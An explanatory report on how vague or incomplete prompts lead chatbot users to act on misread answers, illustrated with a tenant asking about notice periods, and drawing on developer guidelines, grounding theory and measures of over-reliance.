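# Helpfulness and reliance on AI: how vague or incomplete prompts lead people to misuse AI output

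## What it means to misuse AI output after an unclear request

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude answers requests made in ordinary language, called prompts. It runs on a large language model, software that generates each reply from the prompt, the conversation so far and patterns learned in training. Unless the product also supplies something like the user's location or saved notes, the model has no other information about the user. If a prompt leaves out a detail on which the right answer depends, the model can still produce a fluent reply, and someone who acts on it may be using an answer to a question they did not mean to ask.

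A tenant in Edinburgh who rents from a private landlord might ask a chatbot, "How much notice must I give to leave my flat?" without mentioning the country or the type of lease. The chatbot replies, without qualification, that the tenant must give two months' notice in writing. This is right for England, where private tenants have had to give two months since 1 May 2026 unless they have agreed a period with the landlord in writing, according to the housing charity Shelter's legal guide *Tenant ends an assured or assured shorthold tenancy*. In Scotland, 28 days is enough, according to the Scottish Government's *Private residential tenancy* guidance. A tenant in Edinburgh who posts the notice on 23 January can leave on 22 February. If the tenant followed the chatbot's answer, they would plan to leave in late March and pay about a month's extra rent.

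### Reliance and trust

Reliance means acting on an AI output. A tenant who is told "two months" relies on that answer by citing it in a letter to the landlord, but not by merely reading it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review covering autopilots, factory controllers and other automation, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. In this account, beliefs influence attitudes, which influence intentions and then behaviour, but other factors can intervene along the way. An operator who trusts a machine may still not rely on it because they are too busy to switch it on.

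Conversely, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that someone may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. The tenant might think chatbots are poor at law but use the figure anyway because the letter has to go out tonight. A questionnaire about trust would miss this, so evidence of what people do with an answer matters more here than evidence of how they feel about the system.

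*Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, gives the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. Over-reliance is accepting an incorrect output, and under-reliance is rejecting a correct one. Raees and Papangelis stress that appropriate reliance requires some ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. A person who accepts everything from a very accurate system will mostly get correct answers, but is merely complying and will accept the wrong answers too. Researchers have not agreed on a single formal measure of appropriate reliance.

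### Misuse and disuse

In a 1997 paper on automation, Parasuraman and Riley described the same failures, using "misuse" for over-reliance and "disuse" for neglect or underuse. False alarms often caused disuse because people stop listening to a warning that keeps going off when nothing is wrong.

Neither "misuse" nor "disuse" implies malice here, although current writing about AI often uses "misuse" to mean deliberate harm, such as using a chatbot to help write malware. Lee and See say misuse happens when people "inadvertently violate critical assumptions" and so rely on automation when they should not. In one of their examples, the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. As an example of disuse, they cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers that could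 have helped them. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) extend the point to language models and treat over-reliance as typically unintentional.

The phrase about critical assumptions fits the tenant's case rather well. The answer "two months" depends on the assumption that the flat is in England, and the tenant violates that assumption without knowing about it.

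Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for designers and managers automating a task without due regard for how people will then perform. They held that this can promote misuse and disuse. So even under the original definitions, someone can misuse a system without being entirely at fault.

### Four ways a request can be unclear

An unclear request is any prompt that does not settle what the user wants. It can fall short in at least four ways.

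- **Vague.** A key word has no fixed meaning. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) offers the example "Which continent is the most diverse?" The answer turns on whether "diverse" refers to languages, species, incomes or something else.
- **Incomplete.** The question is plain enough but lacks a fact that the answer depends on. The tenant's question is of this kind.
- **Ambiguous.** The words support two or more distinct readings. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, use a question about a Rolling Stones song: "Who is the female singer on Gimme Shelter?" On the recording it is Merry Clayton; on tour it was Lisa Fischer.
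- **Resting on a false premise.** The question takes for granted something untrue. Suppose a private tenant in England asks in December 2026 how to get out of a fixed term early. Most private fixed terms there ended automatically on 1 May 2026, so there is probably no fixed term to get out of.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact definition of an incomplete, or underspecified, request. A request is underspecified if at least two full sets of circumstances are consistent with the information the system already has but lead to different answers. The paper measures how much is missing by *k*, the smallest number of further facts guaranteed to settle the answer.

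For the tenant, those facts include the country, whether the landlord is private or social (a council or housing association), and whether the two sides have agreed a notice period in writing. A tenant who writes "I rent privately in Scotland" has given nearly enough information. A private tenant in England needs to say more, because a written agreement there can set any period up to two months, and tenants whose landlord served a valid eviction notice before 1 May 2026 may still be under the old rules.

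Researchers classify unclear requests differently. Huang and colleagues separate ambiguity, where it is uncertain which problem the user means to pose, from underspecification, where the problem is clear but facts about the case are missing. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) has five dimensions of ambiguity: linguistic, intentional, contextual, epistemic and interactional. *Clarifying Ambiguities* (2025) has three types, and argues that the categories in earlier schemes come down to two things a model can do: work out what the query means or get it specified further. In what follows, "underspecified" has a broad sense that covers any request lacking the information needed to choose between several reasonable answers, whether the request is vague, incomplete or ambiguous.

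The categories are still worth separating because each problem has a different fix. A vague word needs a definition, an incomplete question needs the missing fact, and an ambiguous question needs a choice between readings. A false premise needs a correction, and the user may have nothing to add because the mistake is in what they believe.

### A true answer to another question

An answer can fail the tenant by being false. Until 1 May 2026, the minimum notice for most private tenants in England was four weeks. A chatbot that gives a private tenant in Leeds that figure today, based on the old law, has made a factual error.

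The answer "two months", given to a tenant in Edinburgh, is a different sort of failure. It is true of England, which the tenant's request did not exclude. But the tenant's intent was to leave this particular flat lawfully and without paying for longer than necessary, and the answer does not fit that intent. A response that fits the words of a request but not the intent is a misreading. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework*, a guide for people who build AI products, counts correct responses that miss the user's intent among the mistakes to plan for, alongside incorrect and missing information.

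The standard definition of appropriate reliance works badly for misreadings because it sorts outputs into correct and incorrect. A researcher who checked "two months" against English law would mark it correct and credit the tenant with good judgment for accepting it. Passi and colleagues concede a related weakness, which is that most studies assume someone knows the right answer in advance and that an output is either wholly right or wholly wrong. To cover misreadings, a definition has to include whether the output serves the person's purpose.

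| The output is | The person acts on it | The person sets it aside |
|---|---|---|
| True, and fits the person's case | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| False | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |
| True, but of another question | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

It is sometimes impossible to tell the two failures apart from the text of a reply. If the tenant in Leeds is told "four weeks", that could be the repealed English rule, which would make it a factual error. It could also be the current Scottish rule, or the current minimum for social tenants in England, which would make it a misreading. Up-to-date facts would correct the error, while a question about the tenant's circumstances would resolve the misreading. Baan and colleagues make much the same distinction. They want the system to seek clarification when the uncertainty is about the question and to abstain when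 it is about the facts.

People will probably find misreadings harder to notice than false statements. They can usually catch a false statement by looking it up, but that may not expose a misreading. If the tenant in Edinburgh searches for the two-month rule, one of the results may well be *If your tenant wants to leave*, official guidance for landlords in England, which gives the same two months. The search would then seem to confirm an answer that is wrong for Edinburgh. The reply itself is also unlikely to look odd. Passi and colleagues warn that users often treat fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy, and a misreading can have all three.

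People also have trouble seeing what they have left out of a question. The tenant knows where the flat is, and for that reason may not think to mention it. Huang and colleagues argue that ambiguity is usually noticeable because the competing readings are in the words, whereas missing information "leaves no such trace". They add that the person typing can seldom tell which facts the model is missing.

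Misreadings are hard to notice mainly when the reply does not state its assumption. Many are obvious, and some factual errors, such as an outdated legal rule, are also hard for a layperson to catch. The tenant has one advantage with a misreading that they lack with a factual error, because they know the missing fact. If the reply had begun "In England", the tenant would have seen the problem at once, without knowing any law.

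### The argument in four steps

*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) argues that a single best-guess answer to an ambiguous query depends on hidden assumptions about what the user wants, and that errors in those assumptions can spread into later decisions. Spelled out in full, the argument has four steps, each of which could be false.

1. **People leave things out.** Their prompts lack details that would change the answer. If people mostly supplied what mattered, the rest would concern a rare case.
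2. **The system guesses instead of asking.** "Guess" is shorthand. It means that the reply fits one version of the request when other versions were open, whatever did or did not go on inside the model.
3. **The answer does not show the guess.** It contains no "assuming you live in England", so the person has nothing to compare with their own situation.
4. **The person acts on it.** They send the letter or run the code, without first finding out that the answer was for someone else.

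Observers can tell the second and third steps apart by reading the AI's replies. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which examines AI agents that carry out long research tasks, sorts their behaviour on underspecified queries into three categories. Under "Ask", the agent asks the user a question before answering. Under "Assume", it answers and states its assumption. Under "Unaware", it answers with no explicit sign that anything was missing. The argument fails at step two under "Ask" and at step three under "Assume", so it reaches the person only under "Unaware". *ClarEval* (2026), a test of coding assistants, calls this pattern "silent failure". In its example, the assistant takes an instruction to "clean up" data to mean deleting entries with missing values, which may not be what the user meant.

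The four steps leave out one condition, which is that the guess must also be wrong. Most tenants in the United Kingdom live in England, so a system that silently assumes England will usually be right, and a system that always asks will waste most people's time. Suppose that 60 out of 100 questions about notice periods leave out the country, and the system answers 50 of those without asking. It guesses wrong in 10 of those cases and fails to state its assumption in 8 of the 10, and 4 of those 8 people act on the answer. A study that measured only how many questions left out the country, or only how many the system answered without asking, would provide little evidence about how many people acted on a wrong answer. Showing that unclear prompts cause substantial over-reliance requires evidence on every step, preferably from the same people and the same requests.

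People who accept the argument propose two remedies. The first is better prompts, which address step one. The user writes a fuller request, perhaps with guidance or training, or software rewrites the request before the model answers it. But the tenant has to know that the country matters, and someone who knew that would probably have mentioned it. The second is clarification, which addresses step two. The system asks a question such as "Which country is the flat in, and is your landlord private?" before answering. The system then has to spot the gap instead of the tenant, and each question adds an exchange, even when the guess would have been right. Both remedies address misread requests, so neither would have helped the tenant in Leeds if the chatbot was relying on the old law.

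## What developers ask of a helpful answer to an unclear request

Developers partly determine whether a chatbot guesses, admits that it is guessing or asks a question when a request is unclear, and two of the largest have published their views on what it should do. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes the values and behaviour it wants from its models in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, does the same in its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025). Both companies use these documents in training.

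The documents are good evidence of what developers intend, but not of how their models behave. Anthropic warns in its preface that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the constitution. OpenAI concedes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe as a "north star" in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 published statements about behaviour and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. Other language models judged the responses, and at least one of the tested models, GPT-4.1, has since left ChatGPT, so the exact figure is probably a poor guide to today's systems. OpenAI now has its own test suite for measuring compliance.

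### The "helpful, honest, harmless" scheme

Much of the vocabulary comes from an earlier Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). It proposed calling an AI system "aligned" if it is helpful, honest and harmless, and included brief notes on each word.

Unclear requests come up under "helpful". The assistant should make a clear attempt at the task, as concisely and efficiently as possible, and ask relevant follow-up questions when it needs more information. Ideally, it should also redirect ill-informed requests. For example, if someone asks how to build a website in assembly language, a low-level language badly suited to the job, the assistant might suggest another approach.

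These notes support conflicting responses to the tenant who asks about notice without naming a country. An assistant could attempt a concise answer, "two months", or ask a follow-up question, which delays the answer. The notes do not establish which response is better because they do not define when more information is "required".

In an appendix to the paper, Askell, Bai and colleagues imagine an agent whose only desire is to see another agent's desires satisfied. They note in a footnote that it can still fail because it is mistaken about what those desires are. So good intentions, or their equivalent in a language model, do not prevent misreadings. The researchers also considered adding "handleable" to helpful, honest and harmless, which would have made misreading a separate kind of failure, since a handleable assistant responds to feedback and carries out instructions in the way people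 intended.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic now describes helpfulness in terms of what the person wants at several levels. It says Claude should interpret the immediate request "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several options, so giving only one would be too literal. Rewriting an essay's content would be too liberal if the person asked for help with its flow, because they probably want the content left as it is.

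Users have final goals beyond their immediate request. A user who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though not necessarily fix them. Users also have "background desiderata", standards they might not mention even if asked about their goals, such as staying in the same programming language. Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation of the request, the goals and these standards.

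The tenant's immediate desire is a number of weeks or months, and the final goal is to leave without breaking the law or paying extra rent. The country is something like a background desideratum, because the tenant takes it for granted that the answer should be about Scotland.

But most tenants in the United Kingdom live in England, so the most plausible interpretation of the bare question is probably the English one, and plausibility alone would lead Claude to the misreading. Anthropic wants Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but it is debatable whether this covers the tenant's question, which has only one reading and lacks a fact. Attention to the tenant's final goals seems more likely to help. If Claude should mention a bug that nobody asked about, it should presumably also mention that Scotland has a different notice period.

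Anthropic prefers to cultivate judgment in its models rather than set strict rules, though it says this makes their behavior somewhat less predictable. It also holds that being unhelpful is never automatically "safe", which is a reason not to have a chatbot ask questions merely to protect itself.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI is more explicit about when to guess and when to ask. The rules below are from the October 2025 edition, and the current wording may differ. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

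Under OpenAI's October rules, the assistant should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. Before asking, it should look for the missing fact in the conversation or in trusted outside sources. By default, it should then attempt the task and tell the user what further information would help. It should hold back only if a wrong assumption would have consequences that are too serious, or if the task is too ambiguous or difficult to attempt with what it has. OpenAI thinks trivial questions waste people's time, and that it may be better for the assistant to state an assumption the user can correct.

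The Spec illustrates this with sample replies, some of which it marks as violations.

| The user wants | OpenAI's preferred reply | A reply that OpenAI rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Answers for Rochester, New York, and invites a correction | Asks which Rochester |
| The roster of the Giants | Asks which team, or uses a remembered preference | Gives the San Francisco Giants with no context to go on |
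| A Valentine's card for a husband | Asks about tone and shared memories | Writes a generic card |
| Python code translated into JavaScript, with no other text | Assumes one runtime environment and notes it in a code comment | Asks which environment |
| The purpose of a pill in a blurry photo | Asks for the name on the label | Guesses ibuprofen |

The Rochester and Giants examples are a little hard to reconcile. The rejected Giants reply names the San Francisco team, so the user can see the guess, but OpenAI still objects to it as guessing without context. Stating the assumption is apparently not always enough. The most likely explanation is that one Rochester is a much safer guess than the other, while several teams called the Giants are plausible, but OpenAI does not say this.

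The tenant's question looks more like the Rochester example. Under these rules, a good reply might be "In England you normally need to give two months' notice; tell me if you live elsewhere." It could also add the Scottish period, since OpenAI accepts a comprehensive answer as an alternative to a question in cases like the Giants example. A comprehensive answer gets harder to give as more facts are missing. A reply that covered every country, type of landlord and written agreement would be long, and the tenant might not find the part that applies.

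An agent, which can take actions as well as write replies, has more reason to check before guessing. If the tenant says "Give notice on my flat" and the agent has access to their email, a wrong guess would go directly to the landlord. OpenAI wants agents to minimise irreversible harm from misunderstandings. In one of its examples, a user asks for an email clean-up, and the assistant offers to show a list of newsletters before unsubscribing and to archive old promotions instead of deleting them. By the same logic, the tenant's agent should confirm the country and the leaving date before it sends anything.

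The two companies would probably accept the same reply to the tenant, an answer that names England, but for different reasons. OpenAI weighs the drawbacks of guessing against those of asking, while Anthropic reasons from what the person is trying to achieve. OpenAI's rule is a "guideline", its lowest level of authority, so users and the businesses that build on its models can override it, even implicitly. OpenAI therefore allows two products that run on the same model to treat an unclear request differently. Only tests can establish how often models ask in practice.

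### Is a silent guess unhelpful or dishonest?

Askell, Bai and colleagues classed follow-up questions as part of helpfulness, and the constitution discusses how to interpret requests under "Being helpful". OpenAI put its rule on assumptions and questions under "Be honest and transparent", although a stricter rule elsewhere in the Spec requires the assistant to consider the intent behind instructions.

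In *HonestLLM*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2024) clearly favour honesty. They define an honest model as one that recognises its limitations and remains objective without pandering, and so avoids spreading misinformation. They list six situations that call for honesty, including "User Input Not Enough Or With Wrong Information". An example of wrong information is "How do I charge my phone using photosynthesis?" The other situations include questions about current events and requests to process images or sound, so the list puts questions with missing information alongside tasks that a text-only model cannot do.

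Gao and colleagues recognise that an honest reply can still be useless. Their ideal reply gives an explanation or disclaimer, then possible solutions and further guidance. One of their methods prompts a model to write down what is confusing about a query, then gives it those notes with the original answer and asks for a better one. The new reply includes the confusing points as a disclaimer. The user does not have to answer a question first, so this is closer to stating an assumption than to asking for clarification.

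The paper reports large gains on a combined score for honesty and helpfulness, including 124.7% for the small model Mistral-7b. The gains cover all six situations, and a language model assigned the scores. The gains are not evidence that anyone would have avoided acting on a wrong answer.

A misreading can be called dishonest even when the resulting answer is true. Askell, Bai and colleagues note in another footnote that honesty can mean stating only true claims or not causing false beliefs in the listener, and that such conditions can conflict. "Two months" meets the first condition because it is true of England, but it fails the second because it leaves the tenant with a false belief about their own flat. OpenAI's definition of lying by omission would not obviously apply, as it requires the assistant to withhold information deliberately.

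Askell, Bai and colleagues argue that honesty reduces to helpfulness and harmlessness, because an aligned assistant would be honest for the sake of people who value honesty. They list it separately for practical reasons. In principle, then, it need not matter much which of these labels applies to a reply, but it does matter when someone has to score replies.

| The reply | Where the flat is | Is the tenant satisfied that evening? | Does the reply disclose the guess? |
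|---|---|---|---|
| "Two months" | Leeds | Yes | No |
| "Two months" | Edinburgh | Yes | No |
| "In England, two months" | Leeds | Yes | Yes |
| "In England, two months" | Edinburgh | Perhaps not, as they have to ask again | Yes |

If success means a satisfied user, the silent guess does well in both cities, and the best reply for the Edinburgh tenant may get the worst rating. Developers can also use these ratings in training, which may then reward immediate answers. If success means a disclosed guess, a reply fails even though it served the Leeds tenant well, and the reply to the Edinburgh tenant passes although it has not yet answered the question. A vague disclaimer such as "rules vary by location" might also pass without revealing which location the answer is for.

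Disclosure is the better test for reliance, because it gives the Edinburgh tenant a reason to set the answer aside. Satisfaction is also a poor definition of helpfulness. Anthropic says that helpfulness is not "pleasing the user" and ties it to people's deeper interests and intentions. On that view, if a system misreads the request and doesn't disclose its interpretation, the answer is unhelpful even if the tenant is delighted with it. Here, helpfulness means how well a system serves the user's intent, including how it handles an unclear request, so both the outcome and the disclosure count.

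### Ranking the principles by context

Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritization First, Principles Second*, doubt that any single definition or ranking is enough. The definitions of helpfulness they collect range from how well a response fulfils a request to how much it measurably improves people's performance on a task. A fluent answer to the tenant would pass under the first definition, but applying the second would require checking what the tenant did with the answer.

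The proposal is a "priority order", which ranks helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness separately for each scenario. A scenario consists of a task type, a user group and a domain or level of risk. A developer picks the model that scores highest on the top principle and breaks ties with the second principle, then the third. In the strict version, a tiny gain on the top principle outweighs any loss on the others. A relaxed version allows the top score to fall slightly short of its maximum if this improves the score on the next principle.

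The same rule can choose between replies to the tenant. Suppose that all the replies are equally harmless and that someone has given them these invented scores:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Silent guess | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Stated assumption | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Question only | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The strict rule leads to a silent guess if helpfulness ranks first and a bare question if honesty does. With a margin (ε) of 0.05, stating the assumption is the best choice under either ranking, because it is nearly the best option on each principle. In this example, the size of the margin matters more than the ranking, which a developer who argued only about the ranking would miss.

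Adapting to context is reasonable, because a poem can still work after a wrong guess about what the reader wanted, but a legal notice may not. Huang, Gao and colleagues suggest that creative work should put helpfulness first and education should put harmlessness first. They leave it to future work to measure how much weight each principle should get. Unclear requests add to the difficulty because the system has to identify the context before it can apply the right ranking. The word "notice" shows that the tenant's question is about law, but "Make this sound better" alone may not show whether the text is a poem or a letter to a court.

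### Goals for interface designers

Designers control the screen around a model's reply, and Microsoft sets them three goals for appropriate reliance. Designers should give users a realistic picture of what the system can do and how it goes wrong, signal when an answer needs checking, and make it easy to check. Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*, derived these goals from barriers to such reliance that they had seen in multiple studies.

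Microsoft's suggestions include introductory screens and disclaimers for the first goal, highlighted uncertain words and confirmation dialogues for the second, and sources and explanations for the third. These measures work better for factual errors than for misread requests. Highlighting marks words the model gave a low probability, but if the answer is based on the rules in England, "two months" may have a high one. A link to an official page for England could mislead the Edinburgh tenant just as their own search might.

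Some of the same tools could work if designers used them to address the assumption. An introductory screen could explain that the chatbot does not know where the user lives unless told. A confirmation dialogue could ask "Is the flat in England?" before the tenant copies the letter. Vorvoreanu and colleagues warn that measures against over-reliance can backfire, and urge designers to test them with users. Microsoft notes, for instance, that simply including sources can make people trust an answer more.

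## Theory: how an unclear request leads to misplaced reliance

Developers' rules cover what a chatbot should do with the tenant's question, but not why the tenant left out the country or believed the reply. Researchers have offered at least three explanations. One concerns the exchange between the user and the chatbot, another the planning people skip before they type, and another how well people monitor their own thinking.

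### Grounding

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, distinguish uttering a question from succeeding in asking it. In a conversation they quote, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She checks that she heard him correctly, he confirms it, and then she answers. On this account, Alan has not managed to ask her until that point. Grounding is how the two of them reach a shared belief that she has understood him "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes".

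People look for positive evidence of understanding, such as a nod, an "uh huh" or a fitting reply. The reply often reveals a misunderstanding. In a Marx Brothers exchange that Clark and Brennan quote, Miss Dimple asks Chico where she can get hold of him, and he tells her he is very ticklish. She can hear that he has misunderstood, so she rephrases.

The chatbot's answer of "two months" gives the tenant no such clue. It fits a question about notice periods, and people ordinarily treat a fitting answer as evidence that their question was understood.

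Grounding theory also explains the omission. Clark and Brennan hold that people try to minimise the total work both partners do. Offering a rough utterance and letting the listener help fix it often takes less joint effort than composing a perfect one. The tenant's short question would be a sensible opening with a letting agent in Edinburgh, who would already know the country and would probably ask about the lease if it mattered. A chatbot that silently guesses the missing details leaves the question unrepaired.

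How much people put into an utterance depends on the medium and the purpose. Typing takes more effort than talking. A misunderstanding in a letter is slow to repair, so the writer has reason to take more care in advance. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* gives the example of two people arranging to meet at a restaurant. If one will be at the bar anyway, he needs less evidence that the other has understood the time.

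This suggests that the same tenant, with the same knowledge, should write a fuller question to a solicitor who answers by post than to a chatbot that answers in seconds. The other two accounts do not obviously make this prediction. The tenant should also want more evidence that they have been understood if the letter is going out tonight. But the chatbot may not know about the letter, and Clark and Brennan note that two partners can work to different criteria.

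The theory also suggests why stating an assumption might help. British callers to directory enquiries repeated the phone number back more than 70% of the time, which let the operator catch mistakes. Similarly, an answer such as "In England, two months" lets the tenant correct the assumed location.

### The gulf of envisioning

Interface researchers have long used two ideas from the design theorist Donald Norman. The "gulf of execution" is the difficulty of working out how to make a system do something, and the "gulf of evaluation" is the difficulty of interpreting what it did. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* that language models narrow the gulf of execution, because people can simply say what they want. But people then have to work out what they want in enough detail to say it, and predict what the model will do with the request. The paper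 calls this the gulf of envisioning and divides it into three gaps.

- **The capability gap.** The user does not know how to frame the task so that the model can carry it out. The tenant may not realise that working out a notice period starts with the country and the type of lease.
- **The instruction gap.** The user struggles to put the intention into effective words. The tenant writes "my flat", whereas "private residential tenancy", the Scottish legal term, would have given the country away.
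- **The intentionality gap.** The user has no picture of their own of what the output should contain, and so has nothing to compare it with. The tenant goes straight from a question to judging an answer, without the steps in between.

The intentionality gap matters most for reliance because someone who skips the planning writes a request with too little detail and is then poorly equipped to judge the reply. Subramonyam and colleagues warn that such users may become over-reliant.

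Suppose two tenants type the same question, but only one has first read the lease and sketched the letter. According to the envisioning account, that tenant should be better at noticing an answer that does not fit. Grounding theory gives little reason to expect a difference, since the conversations are identical. The envisioning account also predicts that follow-up messages will often fail to correct a bad start, because people fixate on the first solution they see. A tenant might ask the chatbot to turn "two months" into a polite letter without ever reconsidering the figure.

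This paper is theoretical, and much of its support comes from research that predates chatbots. For example, it cites a study in which artists who rearranged and handled objects before drawing them as still lifes produced work that experts rated as more original. Drawing a still life is very different from asking a chatbot about a notice period. The theory also suits open-ended writing, such as a wedding speech, better than factual questions, such as the notice period for a flat, where an answer is either right or wrong.

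The paper's claim that slight changes in wording can produce very different outputs described the models of 2023 and may be less true now. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the broader problem, the gulf of envisioning, as a core challenge. It calls for work both to reduce the effort users need to guide models and to make models better at understanding users.

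### Metacognitive demands

Metacognition is the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues, 2023) compares someone using a chatbot to a manager who delegates work. The manager has to know what they want, break it into tasks, judge the results and change the plan if it isn't working.

People rarely have to state their goals when they do a task themselves. Someone emailing a senior colleague adopts a suitable tone without thinking about it, but to delegate the email they must notice that tone matters and say so. The tenant likewise knows where they live without having to think about it, which would explain why they did not think to mention it.

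To judge the reply, a person needs well-adjusted confidence, which has two parts. Calibration means their overall confidence matches how often they are right. Resolution means they are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. A tenant who thinks "I can spot a bad legal answer about half the time" may be well calibrated but still unable to tell whether they have judged this answer correctly. Fluent text may make this harder, because people tend to process information less carefully when it is easy to read.

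Some experimental evidence supports this half of the account. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip and a staff retreat. In one study, 200 participants could request an AI-written plan. In another, the researchers randomly assigned 300 participants to receive one or not. The researchers had removed a key step from each AI plan. People who chose or relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans but missed key information. Exposure to the advice also raised their confidence in the AI and in themselves.

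All participants saw output from the same prompt, which they couldn't edit. The experiments therefore show that people can overlook a gap in a fluent answer, but they don't show that people's own unclear requests cause such gaps.

The metacognitive account is distinctive in emphasizing differences between people. If two tenants have the same lease, chatbot and deadline, the one who is better at noticing their own assumptions should fare better, and training in that skill should help. Tankelevitch and colleagues also point to research on AI-assisted chess, in which players' self-confidence predicted how much they relied on the AI, but their confidence in the AI did not. If this carries over to chatbots, a tenant's confidence in their own legal knowledge may affect their reliance more than their confidence in the chatbot does. This is uncertain because the chess system did not generate text.

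The account is somewhat hard to disprove, since a researcher can describe almost any bad prompt as a lapse of self-awareness after the fact. A fair test would measure people's self-awareness before they wrote their prompts. All three explanations could also easily apply to the tenant at once.

### Counting misuse

To find out whether unclear requests lead to misuse, researchers need a way to count it. In an invented example, users send a chatbot 100 unclear requests. It misreads 30 of them, and its answers to the other 70 are true and fit what the users wanted. Users accept 60% of the answers to the misread requests and reject 10% of the rest.

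| The chatbot's answer | Users accept | Users set aside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread the request | 18 (misuses) | 12 | 30 |
| Fits the user's intent | 63 | 7 (needless rejections) | 70 |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that people accept, here 18 out of 30, or 60%. The under-reliance rate is the share of good outputs they reject, here 7 out of 70, or 10%. "Over-reliance" figures from different papers can measure different things. For example, Raees and Papangelis list a formula that divides the number of correct first answers people abandoned because of AI advice by the number of cases in which the person and the AI first disagreed.

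The simple rate also ignores what people thought beforehand. A tenant who already believed in the two-month rule would have written the same letter without the chatbot. To deal with this, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures in 2023 that require people to answer once before they see the AI's advice and again afterwards. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, define them as follows:

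- **Relative AI reliance.** Among cases where the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, the share in which the person switches to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance.** Among cases where the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, the share in which the person sticks with the right answer.

Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Suppose all 100 users wrote down a first answer, and in every case exactly one of the two answers, theirs or the chatbot's, served them. Relative AI reliance is then 63/70, or 0.9, and relative self-reliance is 12/30, or 0.4.

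Now suppose instead that 10 of the 18 users who accepted a misread answer had believed it all along, so the chatbot changed only eight users' minds for the worse. Relative self-reliance excludes those 10 users because they did not start out right. It becomes 12/20, or 0.6, while the over-reliance rate is still 60%.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) adapts both measures to advice from language models and adds a ratio, the rate at which people switch to good advice divided by the rate at which they switch to bad advice. The original figures give 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. A value below 1 would mean that people switched to bad advice more readily than to good advice.

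All of these measures require people to give their own answer first, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected one. But people often turn to a chatbot because they have no answer. Asking them for one may also change their behaviour, particularly if the envisioning account is right that planning makes people better judges.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong answers

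Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance does not separate two problems: people may follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, or they may follow it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases.

The paper defines a person's reliance level as the probability that they choose the AI's answer when it differs from their own. It compares people with an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each source is right in each kind of case. The invented example can illustrate this if we again assume that every user has a first answer and that exactly one of the two answers serves them.

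- Accepting every answer would succeed in 70 cases. This is the baseline, the best result available without looking at individual cases.
- An ideal user who could identify every misreading would succeed in all 100.
- The actual users succeeded in 75 cases, the 63 good answers they accepted and the 12 misreadings they set aside.
- They accepted 81 answers in total. An ideal user who had to accept 81 would take all 70 good answers and 11 misread ones, and succeed in 89 cases.

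Guo and colleagues express each loss as a share of the gap between the baseline and the ideal, which is 30 cases here:

Reliance loss = (100 − 89) / 30 = 37%

Discrimination loss = (89 − 75) / 30 = 47%

Of the users' 25 mistakes, 11 come from accepting too many answers and 14 from accepting the wrong ones. A banner telling everyone to be more careful might reduce the 11, but to reduce the 14, users need a cue that distinguishes one case from another, such as the words "In England".

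Guo and colleagues used this distinction to reinterpret an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which gave people AI help with questions from a law school admission test. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations failed to improve results because they led people to over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this accounted for very little of their loss. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

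A combined score can hide the same problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but people overrode incorrect advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). The paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

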